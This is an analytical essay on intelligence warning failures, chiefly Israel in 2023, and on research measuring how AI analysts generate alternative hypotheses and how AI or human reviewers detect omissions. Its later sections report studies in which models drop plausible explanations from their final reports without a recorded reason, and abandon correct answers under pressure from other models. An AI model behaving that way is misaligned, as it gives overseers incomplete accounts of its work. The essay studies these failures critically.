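The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, concluded that Israeli military intelligence had both strategic and tactical warning of a large attack. But no single person seems to have combined the review unit's argument about motive, V.'s comparison of the drills with the plan, and the border soldiers' sightings. Each was easier to dismiss alone, when the drills looked like training or a show for Hamas's supporters and the argument about motive looked like speculation. A committee that later examined the army's investigations found serious faults in organisation and communication, according to All Israel News' *IDF report on its investigations into Oct 7 failures delayed*.

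New technology had made it harder to combine pieces of intelligence. An internal inquiry by Unit 8200 found that officers used to send assessments directly to senior readers, but a new system pooled the data and left analysts to search for what they needed. An analyst who thinks Hamas wants quiet has no reason to search for signs of an invasion.

Government policy also encouraged the assumption. The government allowed money into Gaza to keep Hamas calm, and it wanted troops in the West Bank. Wagner thinks leaders had a political interest in believing that Gaza was safe. He also argues that Israeli analysts relied too much on intuition and rejected structured techniques. A better procedure might have helped by forcing someone to explain in writing why V. was wrong. But Israel already had an alternative assessment from a unit whose job was to write one, so a lack of structured techniques can't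 be the whole explanation.

Even on the night before the attack, army and Shin Bet leaders acted on only part of what they knew. They discussed signs of a possible infiltration and sent a few specialist counter-terrorism units south, but did not warn the border posts. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, ordered that any moves be hidden from Hamas to protect intelligence sources, according to Israel Hayom's *The IDF chief's key decision at 4 a.m* (2024).

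What Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told before the attack remains disputed. According to The New Arab's *Israel PM Benjamin Netanyahu 'twice ignored intel warnings of attack on Israel'*, Haaretz reported that the head of research in military intelligence wrote to him in March and July 2023 that Iran-backed groups, including Hamas, might attack a country weakened by political crisis. Netanyahu has denied that anyone warned him Hamas intended to attack from Gaza. Both accounts could be true, since the letters were about Israel's enemies in general and did not specifically warn about Gaza, and the head of military intelligence was meanwhile telling leaders that Gaza worried him less than the West Bank. Egypt's intelligence chief said he warned Netanyahu ten days before the attack that something big would happen, which Netanyahu's office also denied.

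Much of this evidence comes from leaks, and Wagner suspects that someone chose the leaks to keep attention on the army rather than the government. Official inquiries have been slow to correct the picture. The army published its own review in February 2025. In May 2025 the state comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, told parliament that his staff had sent out drafts of 19 audit reports, but that a High Court injunction had delayed the core ones for over a year (State Comptroller of Israel, *State Comptroller and Ombudsman Matanyahu Englman, before the Knesset State Control Committee*, 2025). Some intelligence reservists complained that the army was still stifling dissent (Ynet, *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*).

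### Where a check can fail

An alternative explanation helps a decision-maker only if somebody raises it, somebody argues for it with evidence, the right people read it, and they act on it. In these cases, the process failed at different steps.

| Case | Alternative explanation | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq had disarmed and was bluffing | No agency raised it in a paper |
| Soviet forces, 1976 | The economy would limit the build-up | Analysts raised it but did not develop it |
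| Israel, 1973 | Egypt's exercise was cover for an attack | A lieutenant developed it, but his superior kept it from senior readers |
| Israel, 2023: border soldiers | Hamas was rehearsing a large assault | They raised it, but analysts did not develop it |
| Israel, 2023: V. | Hamas meant to carry out its plan | Senior officers read it and rejected it |
| Israel, 2023: review unit | Hamas would soon start a confrontation | The head of military intelligence probably heard it, but the assessment stayed the same |

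Some of these placements are uncertain. The army did not heed the review unit's argument, but politicians may never have read it. Acting on an alternative does not require believing it. Officers who thought V. was probably wrong could still have asked what they would expect to see if she were right.

An intelligence service gains little by fixing the wrong stage of the process. Suppose an alternative has a 90 per cent chance of being raised, then an 80 per cent chance of being developed, a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right readers and a 10 per cent chance of changing what they do. It will make a difference about 5 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing that it is raised lifts the figure only to 5.6 per cent, whereas doubling the chance that it changes what readers do lifts the figure to 10 per cent. A new red team would have helped the Iraq estimate much more than it would have helped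 Israel in 2023.

### Betts on routine dissent and false alarms

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that permanent devil's advocacy soon becomes a ritual. Colleagues know that the advocate has to disagree, so they listen politely but often don't act on the objections. Laboratory studies support him, finding that assigned dissenters were less persuasive than sincere ones.

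The logic is the same as with Team B. If a unit argues the contrary case whether or not an attack is coming, readers learn nothing from its disagreement. The head of Israel's review unit seems to have believed his warning, but his readers could hardly tell, because he would have had to challenge them anyway. He could have helped by saying which of his papers were exercises and which were real warnings.

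Betts also argued that making a warning system more sensitive produces more false alarms, which lead people to ignore it. Israel had experienced this in 1973. It raised its readiness that spring after warnings of an Egyptian attack, but Zeira predicted there would be no war, and he was right. This made his next reassurance, in October, more convincing.

Some invented figures illustrate how many false alarms a unit might raise. Suppose one surprise attack happens every ten years, or 520 weeks, and the unit would sound the alarm before 80 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. It would raise about 26 false alarms per decade, and about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real. If the unit lowered its threshold, it might catch 95 per cent of attacks but sound the alarm in 15 per cent of quiet weeks. It would then raise about 78 false alarms per decade, and only about 1 alarm in 80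 would be real. To judge whether Israeli officials were unreasonable to discount the September notes, one would need to know how often the unit had written similar ones in quiet years.

A 3 per cent warning is still useful. It means that a week that normally carries a 0.2 per cent risk is about 15 times as dangerous, which justifies modest precautions but not a full mobilisation. In Wagner's summary, Betts thought some failures were inevitable and that the best response was to prepare for them. In the weeks before the attack, the army moved three battalions from the Gaza border to the West Bank and left understrength units behind. Keeping some of those troops in place would have protected the border better even if every senior analyst had still believed that Hamas wanted quiet.

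## How well AI analysts generate hypotheses, in tests and in use

In 2023 people inside Israeli intelligence came up with the alternative explanation, and their superiors rejected it. An AI analyst that drafts an assessment alone has to come up with the alternatives itself. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well AI models do this. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test so far, a benchmark called HypoArena.

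HypoArena is a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI models. It gives the model unexplained evidence and asks it to propose hypotheses worth investigating, whereas most benchmarks give the model a question to answer. This task is close to the first step of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Most experiments on people skipped that step by giving participants a list of hypotheses.

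### Cases with the conclusions removed

The researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, collected 988 cases from documents in which experts had already reached a conclusion. An AI agent rewrote the material for each case, keeping the facts and removing the conclusions. Another agent checked whether the rewrite still revealed the answer and sent faulty versions back. For an accident at a chemical plant, the tested model might see the timeline, gauge readings, alarms and maintenance history, but not what investigators thought had gone wrong.

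| Subject | Source documents | Cases | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | Journal articles | 244 | One hypothesis |
| Machine learning | Conference papers | 218 | One hypothesis |
| Social science | Journal articles | 163 | One hypothesis |
| IT operations | Companies' reports on outages | 146 | A list |
| Financial analysis | Company filings and analysts' commentary | 114 | A list |
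| Safety investigation | US government accident reports | 103 | A list |

Only the last three subjects, with 363 cases, test whether a model can produce a good list. None of the cases is geopolitical. Accident investigations are probably the nearest to intelligence work, because investigators reason backwards from scattered physical evidence and records. But a mechanical failure involves no deliberate deception of the kind that Saddam Hussein and Hamas both attempted.

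Experts audited 60 of the cases and found that 92 per cent met all four quality criteria. The 60 cases came from biomedical science, finance and social science, so the audit did not cover the accident cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 built all the cases and was also one of the 15 models tested, which may have given it an advantage.

### How the judging works

In HypoArena, an AI model called Seed 2.0 Pro compares two models' hypotheses for the same case and judges which set is better, and by how much. There is no answer key, because a hypothesis can be worth investigating even if the original experts never considered it. Seed 2.0 Pro makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because AI judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first.

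The researchers turn these verdicts into ratings with a formula like those that rank chess players. If two models have strengths a and b, the probability that the model with strength a wins is

P(a wins) = a ÷ [a + b + θ√(ab)]

where θ reflects how common ties are. With strengths of 3 and 1 and a θ of 0.5, the stronger model would win 62 per cent of comparisons and tie 18 per cent. The published ratings put such strengths on a scale centred on 1500.

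When the models answered directly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and GPT-5.4 third, with more than 360 points between the best model and the worst. The researchers also entered a "reference" set of hypotheses, which GPT-5.4 had extracted from the expert documents. This set ranked fourth, though a second AI judge ranked it seventh. No human wrote hypotheses for the test, so the fourth-place result doesn't mean that three models did better than human experts.

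Human experts also made 1,500 comparisons. Their ranking of the models was very close to the AI judge's in finance but much less so in biomedical science, where the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.53. The two AI judges produced similar rankings but disagreed on about a third of individual comparisons. Such a judge seems good enough to compare models when its judgments are averaged over hundreds of cases, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of two drafts is better.

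Scoring each answer separately worked less well. When Seed 2.0 Pro graded answers from 1 to 5, every model averaged at least 4, and the reference rose to first place. An auditor who has an AI model grade a single draft should therefore expect a high mark even if the draft is not among the best.

A high rating does not show that a list is complete either. The judge is told to reward breadth, but also that "Selectivity is expertise" and that a few well-grounded hypotheses beat many loosely grounded ones. In 2002, an AI analyst might therefore have lost points for listing the hypothesis that Iraq was bluffing about its weapons, because there was little direct evidence for it.

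The reference hypotheses for the accident cases also can't be used to check whether a model's list included the official cause, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to find each accident's official cause and then write hypotheses "at a different level of specificity or from a different analytical angle". Somebody could instead check the lists against the 103 accident reports, which state the cause. That would be close to the study that Artner and colleagues proposed for human analysts.

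### What happened when models used structured techniques

Zhong and colleagues had every model answer directly and, in a separate test, let it choose from 12 "skills" adapted from a textbook on structured techniques by Heuer and Randolph Pherson. The model ran the skills it chose in sequence, passing the results of each to the next. The skills include ACH, an assumptions check, brainstorming, devil's advocacy, a premortem and "what if?" analysis.

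The effects of the skills varied widely across the 15 models, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model when answering directly, gained 88 points with the skills, and the share of comparisons it won rose from 12 per cent to 21. Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60 points, and its share fell from 72 per cent to 57. Stronger models did not systematically gain more or less than weaker ones (the rank correlation was −0.10).

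That average hides a difference between the two kinds of task. Averaging the published ratings separately for each gives these figures:

| Task | Models that improved with the skills | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Propose one hypothesis | 3 of 15 | −25 points |
| Propose a list | 11 of 15 | +25 points |
| All cases | 9 of 15 | 0 points |

For every model, the skills had a better effect on the list tasks than on the single-hypothesis tasks. Several of the skills, including ACH and brainstorming, involve producing or comparing several explanations, so they may suit list tasks better. But the two kinds of task also differed in their subjects and source documents, so the number of hypotheses may not be the reason. The gain is also modest. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, as the win rates suggest, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 of every 100 comparisons that are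 not ties.

An auditor needs to know whether the lists became broader, and the available scores suggest that they did not. In finance, the only subject with published scores for each criterion, the average mark for breadth fell for nine models, rose for four and stayed the same for two. No average changed by more than 0.2 on the five-point scale. Small improvements might not show up because the marks bunch near the top of the scale, but these results do not support the idea that structured techniques lead AI models to cover more explanations.

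The largest gain in head-to-head comparisons was Kimi K2.5's 207 points in finance, but its average mark there from the same judge fell from 4.01 to 3.73. The evidence for the skills' effects comes from only one AI judge, because the published comparison with the second judge covers only direct answers.

All this makes it hard to recommend structured techniques for AI analysts in general. A service could test its own system with and without them on its own kind of question, but it would have to repeat the test after each upgrade. Kimi K2.6, the successor to the model that gained most, gained only 9 points. Developers have since replaced the leading models in HypoArena with stronger ones, which could perform quite differently with the same skills.

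### Candidate compression

Zhong and colleagues read the models' intermediate work and found one way the skills could do harm. In several cases, a model had identified many plausible explanations in its notes but submitted only a narrow set. The researchers call this candidate compression and saw it particularly when models used the skills.

Suppose an AI analyst is trying to explain the two brigades at the border. It lists four possibilities in its brainstorming notes: an exercise, a coercive signal, an attack and a crackdown on the striking miners. It then fills in an ACH matrix for the three explanations that concern the neighbouring country, writes a devil's advocacy paper against the leading one and drafts its report from those two documents. The crackdown is missing from the report, although the analyst never gave a reason for rejecting it.

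Analysts have to drop some hypotheses, because a paper with thirty explanations would be useless to a minister. It is reasonable, for example, to rule out a crackdown because the strike ended last week. But an analyst who drops a hypothesis that the evidence still supports, without recording why, has made a mistake.

The researchers noticed candidate compression in several logs and describe it as a "possible failure mode", but they did not count how often it happened, so it is unclear how common it is. They also saw weaker models produce only a few familiar hypotheses when the evidence supported many more. Searching the notes would not reveal those missing hypotheses.

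### Similar answers from different models

One remedy is to run the AI analyst several times, or use several models, and merge the lists of hypotheses. Merging worked well for people in the Oklahoma experiments, but the gain depended on how much their lists differed.

AI models' lists may be much more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found similar repetition when they had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates.

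Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. A service that buys a second model from another company, whether to draft or to criticise, may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

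Running an AI analyst several times may add little if the runs tend to miss the same explanations. Suppose one run has a 50 per cent chance of listing the true explanation. If runs were independent, at least one of four would list it 94 per cent of the time. But if the four runs either all list it or all miss it in 80 per cent of cases, and are independent only in the rest, the chance falls to 59 per cent, which is only 9 points higher than for a single run.

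None of these three studies asked models to explain an event, and writing a metaphor for time has more possible answers than explaining why two brigades moved. The amount of repetition could therefore be very different in intelligence work. An intelligence service could measure it by running a model repeatedly on its own past cases and counting how many new explanations each extra run adds.

While building their cases, Zhong and colleagues also found that the models' hypotheses tended to become similar when arguments were taken directly from the source documents, so they widened the background material and removed traces of the original author's reasoning. An intelligence service may have the same problem if it gives an AI analyst last year's assessments to read. If every earlier paper on Iraq treats hidden weapons as a fact, four separate runs could all start from that assumption.

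### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The person who writes the instructions can also narrow the list without meaning to. An AI analyst asked only "Will the country invade before winter?" can answer well with a probability and never mention the miners. It may omit the crackdown because it wasn't asked to explain why two brigades have moved to the border.

Rewording a prompt can change a language model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In 2024 Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth asked five language models to recommend actions in a simulated military crisis, in their own words. The recommendations varied substantially between runs, and some had little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could alter the recommendations more than random variation did.

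This can be consistent with the evidence that models repeat themselves, because two drafts can recommend opposite actions and still share an assumption. One may call for mobilisation and the other for talks, while both assume that the brigades threaten the neighbouring country. Differences between drafts are therefore weak evidence that the model has considered a wide range of explanations. The crisis study measured differences in recommended actions rather than in lists of hypotheses, and its models are now old.

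A question may also reveal what the person asking already believes. Defense One (2026) reported on a Princeton study from February in which a popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect on people as evidence confirming their existing views, and gave them false confidence. The study did not compare different wordings of a question, but it suggests that an analyst who discusses a favourite explanation with a chatbot may become more confident without learning of any alternative.

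### A staff college trial

The US Army's Command and General Staff College tried AI agents on mission analysis, a task closer to strategic assessment. Before anyone chooses a plan, a military staff works out what an order requires, what the enemy may do, which facts and assumptions matter, and what the risks are. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared 14 students who did this mostly by hand with two who used AI agents.

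The pair built the agents on Palantir software, with language models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One agent read the whole scenario and listed tasks, assumptions and risks. Another studied only the intelligence annex, the base order and relevant doctrine. The third combined the first two agents' outputs into a timeline and a mission statement, and the last turned everything into a briefing.

The 14 students took about five hours, and the pair took two, including an hour setting up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the students spent roughly 70 person-hours and the pair spent 4. The authors judged the AI-assisted briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the students' version, or 90 per cent if they excluded slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. They found the AI-written problem and mission statements clearer than the students'.

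These percentages measure how closely the agents' work resembled the human product, with 100 per cent meaning an exact match. An enemy plan that both the agents and the students overlooked would not lower the score, while one that only the agents found could have counted against them. Weist and Kepley also report that the AI exposed hidden assumptions, but they give no example. The trial had one pair, one staff and one scenario, so it supports the claim about speed much better than any claim about completeness.

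In the trial, parts of the AI-assisted briefing, such as the risk assessments, were missing, which the paper attributes to gaps in the instructions. Comparing the briefing with the students' version made these omissions easy to spot. An auditor usually has no second assessment for comparison, so a hypothesis lost through a badly written instruction would be harder to notice.

The arrangement of the agents could also make candidate compression permanent. The agent that wrote the briefing saw only what the other agents had produced, not the original scenario, so it would have had no evidence from which to recover an explanation that an earlier agent had dropped. Giving it the source documents would remove that obstacle, though it might still overlook the explanation.

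### The false report about a Chinese ship

The best-known failure of AI in intelligence work so far was of another kind. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

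An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

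The published accounts do not mention a formal review of the report before it circulated. The analyst missed the error, and commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The report's familiar format apparently made it more credible. A reader might have asked where a chatbot's answer pasted into an email came from, but the second use of AI made the same claim look like ordinary intelligence reporting.

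Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They called off the operation after finding that the report relied on AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. It is unclear what prompted them to look. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's finding that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

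The account depends on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The claim about war is hard to assess because nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

A false fact like this differs from a framing error. A reviewer could have checked the claim about the cargo against the manifest and the intercepts, and labelling it as a chatbot's inference would have warned readers, but neither step would reveal an omitted hypothesis.

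The two errors may have overlapped in this case. Suppose the manifest listed high-strength metal tubes, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. A chatbot that reported only the nuclear use would have left out the civilian explanation as well as stating something false, much as the CIA discounted the possibility that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. Outsiders don't know what the manifest said, so they can't tell whether this happened.

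On 22 September IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had asked for inspectors general to investigate the episode. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. Both alleged failures involve wrong information. Omissions are harder to discover, so the lack of news stories about them is poor evidence that they are rare.

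## How well AI and human reviewers notice what is missing

An auditor who suspects that an AI analyst has left something out can ask a second AI model or a person to look for it. How well either reviewer does depends largely on what they can compare the draft with. The task should be easiest for a reviewer who has a complete version of the same text.

### Comparing a draft with the original

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested this. They took poems, number sequences and code changes, deleted about a tenth of each, and gave 14 language models both versions. The models had to list exactly what was missing. The researchers scored the lists with F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed items that really were missing) and recall R (the share of missing items that the model listed):

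F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 per cent, and no model scored above 40 per cent on the code changes. Models were much better at spotting additions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code, the three models they tried scored at least 86 per cent, compared with between 29 and 74 per cent on deletions from the same kinds of text.

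Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deleted lines because attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to one another, has nothing to act on where a line is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36 per cent on average, which fits that explanation. But a placeholder also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help whatever the cause. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an auditor looking for a single omitted hypothesis.

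An ordinary file-comparison program can do this task perfectly, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested. The scores therefore matter less than the gap between how well models spot additions and how well they spot deletions, which has appeared again in newer, more realistic tests.

### Comparing a draft with its sources

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-written notes of medical consultations. Clinics often check such notes with a second AI model, called a judge, which has the transcript but no complete note to compare the draft with. The main test used 293 notes that each lacked one fact from the transcript and 202 that each contained one added or altered fact.

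The researchers tested eight versions of the judge and measured how often each gave a flawed note a lower score than its correct copy, counting ties as half. The rate was 79 to 94 per cent for added or altered facts but only 50 to 63 per cent for omissions, where random guessing would give 50 per cent.

In practice, nobody has a correct copy to compare against, so the judge has to assess each note on its own. Instructing judges that gave yes-or-no answers to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes. They flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the incomplete notes, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones.

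Changing the task worked better. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. They tested this both as a series of separate steps and as a single prompt. The last column of the table gives the chance that a note that passes the check is still incomplete, assuming half of all notes are incomplete.

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Chance that a passed note is incomplete |
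|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 50% |
| List facts, then check each, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 44% |
| List facts, then check each, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 40% |

A flag from either of the lower two methods is worth following up, but a pass is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. Listing the facts may not explain all of the improvement, because the single prompt did little better than chance until the researchers also let the model reason at length before answering.

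An auditor could use the same approach on an intelligence draft by listing the facts in the source reports and checking which ones the draft leaves out. This might have caught the passage about Putin's ambivalence that the 2016 Russia assessment omitted. It would be harder with four hundred reports than with one consultation, because a good assessment leaves out most of its source material, and someone has to decide which omissions matter.

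Judges also did worst when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An assessment can have a similar fault if it mentions the miners' strike in a paragraph on the economy without connecting it to the two brigades. A check for missing facts would not flag the strike, even though the list of explanations would still omit the crackdown.

### When the reviewer has to think of the missing item

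In the case of the brigades, no source reported that the troops were there to deal with the miners, so somebody had to infer it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave AI models lists of words that were supposed to match a dictionary definition. Some lists were correct, some contained two wrong words and some lacked two right ones. The models had to say what to remove and what to add.

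Two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family caught 71 and 86 per cent of the wrong words but only 10 and 15 per cent of the missing ones. A larger Qwen model found 38 per cent of the missing words, partly because it suggested more changes of every kind, including more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already correct.

The researchers then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the definitions and on an easier task. The easier task gave the model all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it only had to check each word. The table compares how often the model found a planted error with how often it proposed the same kind of change to a correct list.

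| Task | Planted errors found | Correct lists it wanted to change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: remove wrong words | 94.3% | 64.0% | 30.3 points |
| Simple rule: add missing words | 63.6% | 54.4% | 9.2 points |
| Definition: remove wrong words | 85.8% | 65.4% | 20.4 points |
| Definition: add missing words | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 points |

GPT-5.1 found 64 per cent of the missing words, but it also proposed adding words to more than half of the lists that lacked nothing. The 9-point difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Subtracting one rate from the other is somewhat harsh, since the model got credit for an omission only if it named the right word, while any addition to a correct list counted against it. But wrong words were scored the same way, and the model did clearly better on those.

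Chen and colleagues also asked models to write such lists from scratch, normally without letting them reason first. When a simple rule decided what belonged, allowing GPT-5.1 to reason raised its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98. When the models had to write tests for computer code, which no simple rule can generate, reasoning greatly helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but did not help GPT-5.1. Explaining a troop movement is more like writing those tests, because no rule generates the plausible explanations.

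One of their experiments bears on whether to run an AI analyst several times. Single attempts by four Qwen models contained between 28 and 42 per cent of the correct words. Merging ten attempts by the same model raised this to between 43 and 55 per cent, so about half were still missing. The merged lists also contained many wrong words. When the models then filtered their own lists, the results were no better overall than a single attempt.

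### Why a draft can meet every standard and still be incomplete

Suppose two governments receive the same paper about military activity on a border, and it lists only two explanations, an exercise and an invasion. The first government's files suggest no other explanation, so the list is as complete as anyone could ask. The second government's files include reports that point to a coup, so the paper has omitted a hypothesis. A reviewer who reads only the paper has to give it the same grade in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

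Improving the written standards cannot stop reviewers from missing omissions as long as they apply those standards to the text alone. Chen and colleagues argue more formally that even a reviewer who can judge perfectly whether any named item belongs on a list cannot certify that the list is complete without checking everything left off it or having independent evidence of what it should contain.

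Repeated review can make an incomplete list look better. Suppose five explanations are plausible, and a draft lists three of them along with one that is not. If a reviewer strikes out the implausible one, the draft's precision (the share of its explanations that are plausible) rises from 75 per cent to 100, but it still covers only three of the five. When a reviewer says an alternative is thinly supported, the author can also satisfy them by deleting it, which is quicker than finding more evidence. AI reviewers may add to the problem, since GPT-5.1 proposed removing words from about 64 per cent of the lists that had nothing wrong with them.

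Intelligence services have begun to ask how to check AI-written text against their standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how to verify that AI summaries are objective, independent of political consideration and traceable to their sources. Traceability is the easiest of these to check automatically, because software can compare a sentence with the report it cites. The question leaves out the analysis of alternatives, the standard in Directive 203 that matters most for omissions. The CIA's planned AI coworkers, which will compare drafts with tradecraft standards, will also be limited in detecting omissions if they see only the draft.

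IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has a more ambitious project called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). The software is meant to work like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning, making suggestions while an analyst writes. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes how it would point analysts to important evidence they have not considered and help them work out which alternative explanations have the strongest support. The agency planned to spend nearly four years on the technology and have an independent team test it, but acknowledged that there was "no guarantee of success". The programme's page, IARPA's *REASON*, sets out these aims but gives no results.

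REASON's search for evidence seems more likely to reveal an omission than its comparison of alternative explanations, which requires a list of them. An analyst writing about an invasion might think of a crackdown if the software brought up the miners' strike. But the software would have to identify the labour dispute as relevant to a paper about an invasion, and the human analysts in that example had filed the strike under domestic politics. IARPA's own example of an error to avoid is Curveball. A search for contrary evidence could well have exposed his false reports, which is useful but deals with bad sources more than with missing hypotheses.

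### AI devil's advocates in human groups

Software can also challenge people while they are still deciding. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 138 groups of three, who discussed three job candidates in an online chat. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation, summarised it, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best.

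With the AI, 56.5 per cent of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. This result did not depend on whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known, compared with 1.7 without the AI.

This is a large gain from a cheap tool, but the groups received all three kinds of help, so it is hard to tell how much came from devil's advocacy. The researchers also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from helping people agree. Because everyone knew the three candidates from the start, the experiment could not show whether an AI facilitator leads a group to consider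 more options.

The usefulness of an AI devil's advocate may depend on what it challenges. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment that Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions. The groups had a recommendation from a separate AI system, and the devil's advocate seemed most useful when it challenged that recommendation instead of the group's majority view. This is encouraging for auditors, who would also use it to challenge an AI system's work.

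An AI advocate may help people who already disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that a junior member of one group felt less isolated when the software also objected. But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort. V., the Israeli non-commissioned officer whose superiors dismissed her comparison of Hamas's drills with its attack plan, might have welcomed this support, though her superiors could have dismissed the software too.

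### When AI critics give in to one another

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models debate each other, arguing for rival answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. But the researchers supplied both answers and assigned each model a side, so nobody had to come up with an answer and neither model could concede.

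Models that can revise their answers often do so for bad reasons. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what others seem to believe. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites work by Wynn and colleagues in which debate made groups of models less accurate over time, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models gave up correct answers under pressure from the others. *The Cost of Consensus* itself concludes that copies of one model do better when they correct their answers separately than when they debate without guidance.

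*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measures the problem by looking at debates in which the models disagree at first and at least one of them is right. The share of these debates that end without every model giving the right answer is the rate of "disagreement collapse".

An auditor would need a different measure, because this one rewards agreement on the right answer. Suppose one of four models suggests a crackdown on the miners as the explanation, then drops the idea because the other three favour an attack. Even if an attack is the most likely explanation, the minister should hear about the possible crackdown. A service that uses debating models could save each model's list of hypotheses before the debate and count how many the models drop without giving a reason.

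### Whether AI can judge work that has no answer key

A critic who raises many objections also has to know which ones matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking AI models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. As with many strategic assessments, nobody can look up which proposal is better, so the benchmark relies on experts' preferences. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals about which the researchers felt confident and whose scores clearly differed.

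The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and even the best result may reflect some luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well at other tasks therefore does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

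The experts' preferences are an uncertain standard. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53 per cent. A reader of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong also objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

TASTE suggests that an auditor should not let one AI model decide which of a critic's twenty objections deserves an answer. It did not test whether models notice omissions, because it showed them both proposals.

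### Human reviewers and AI drafts

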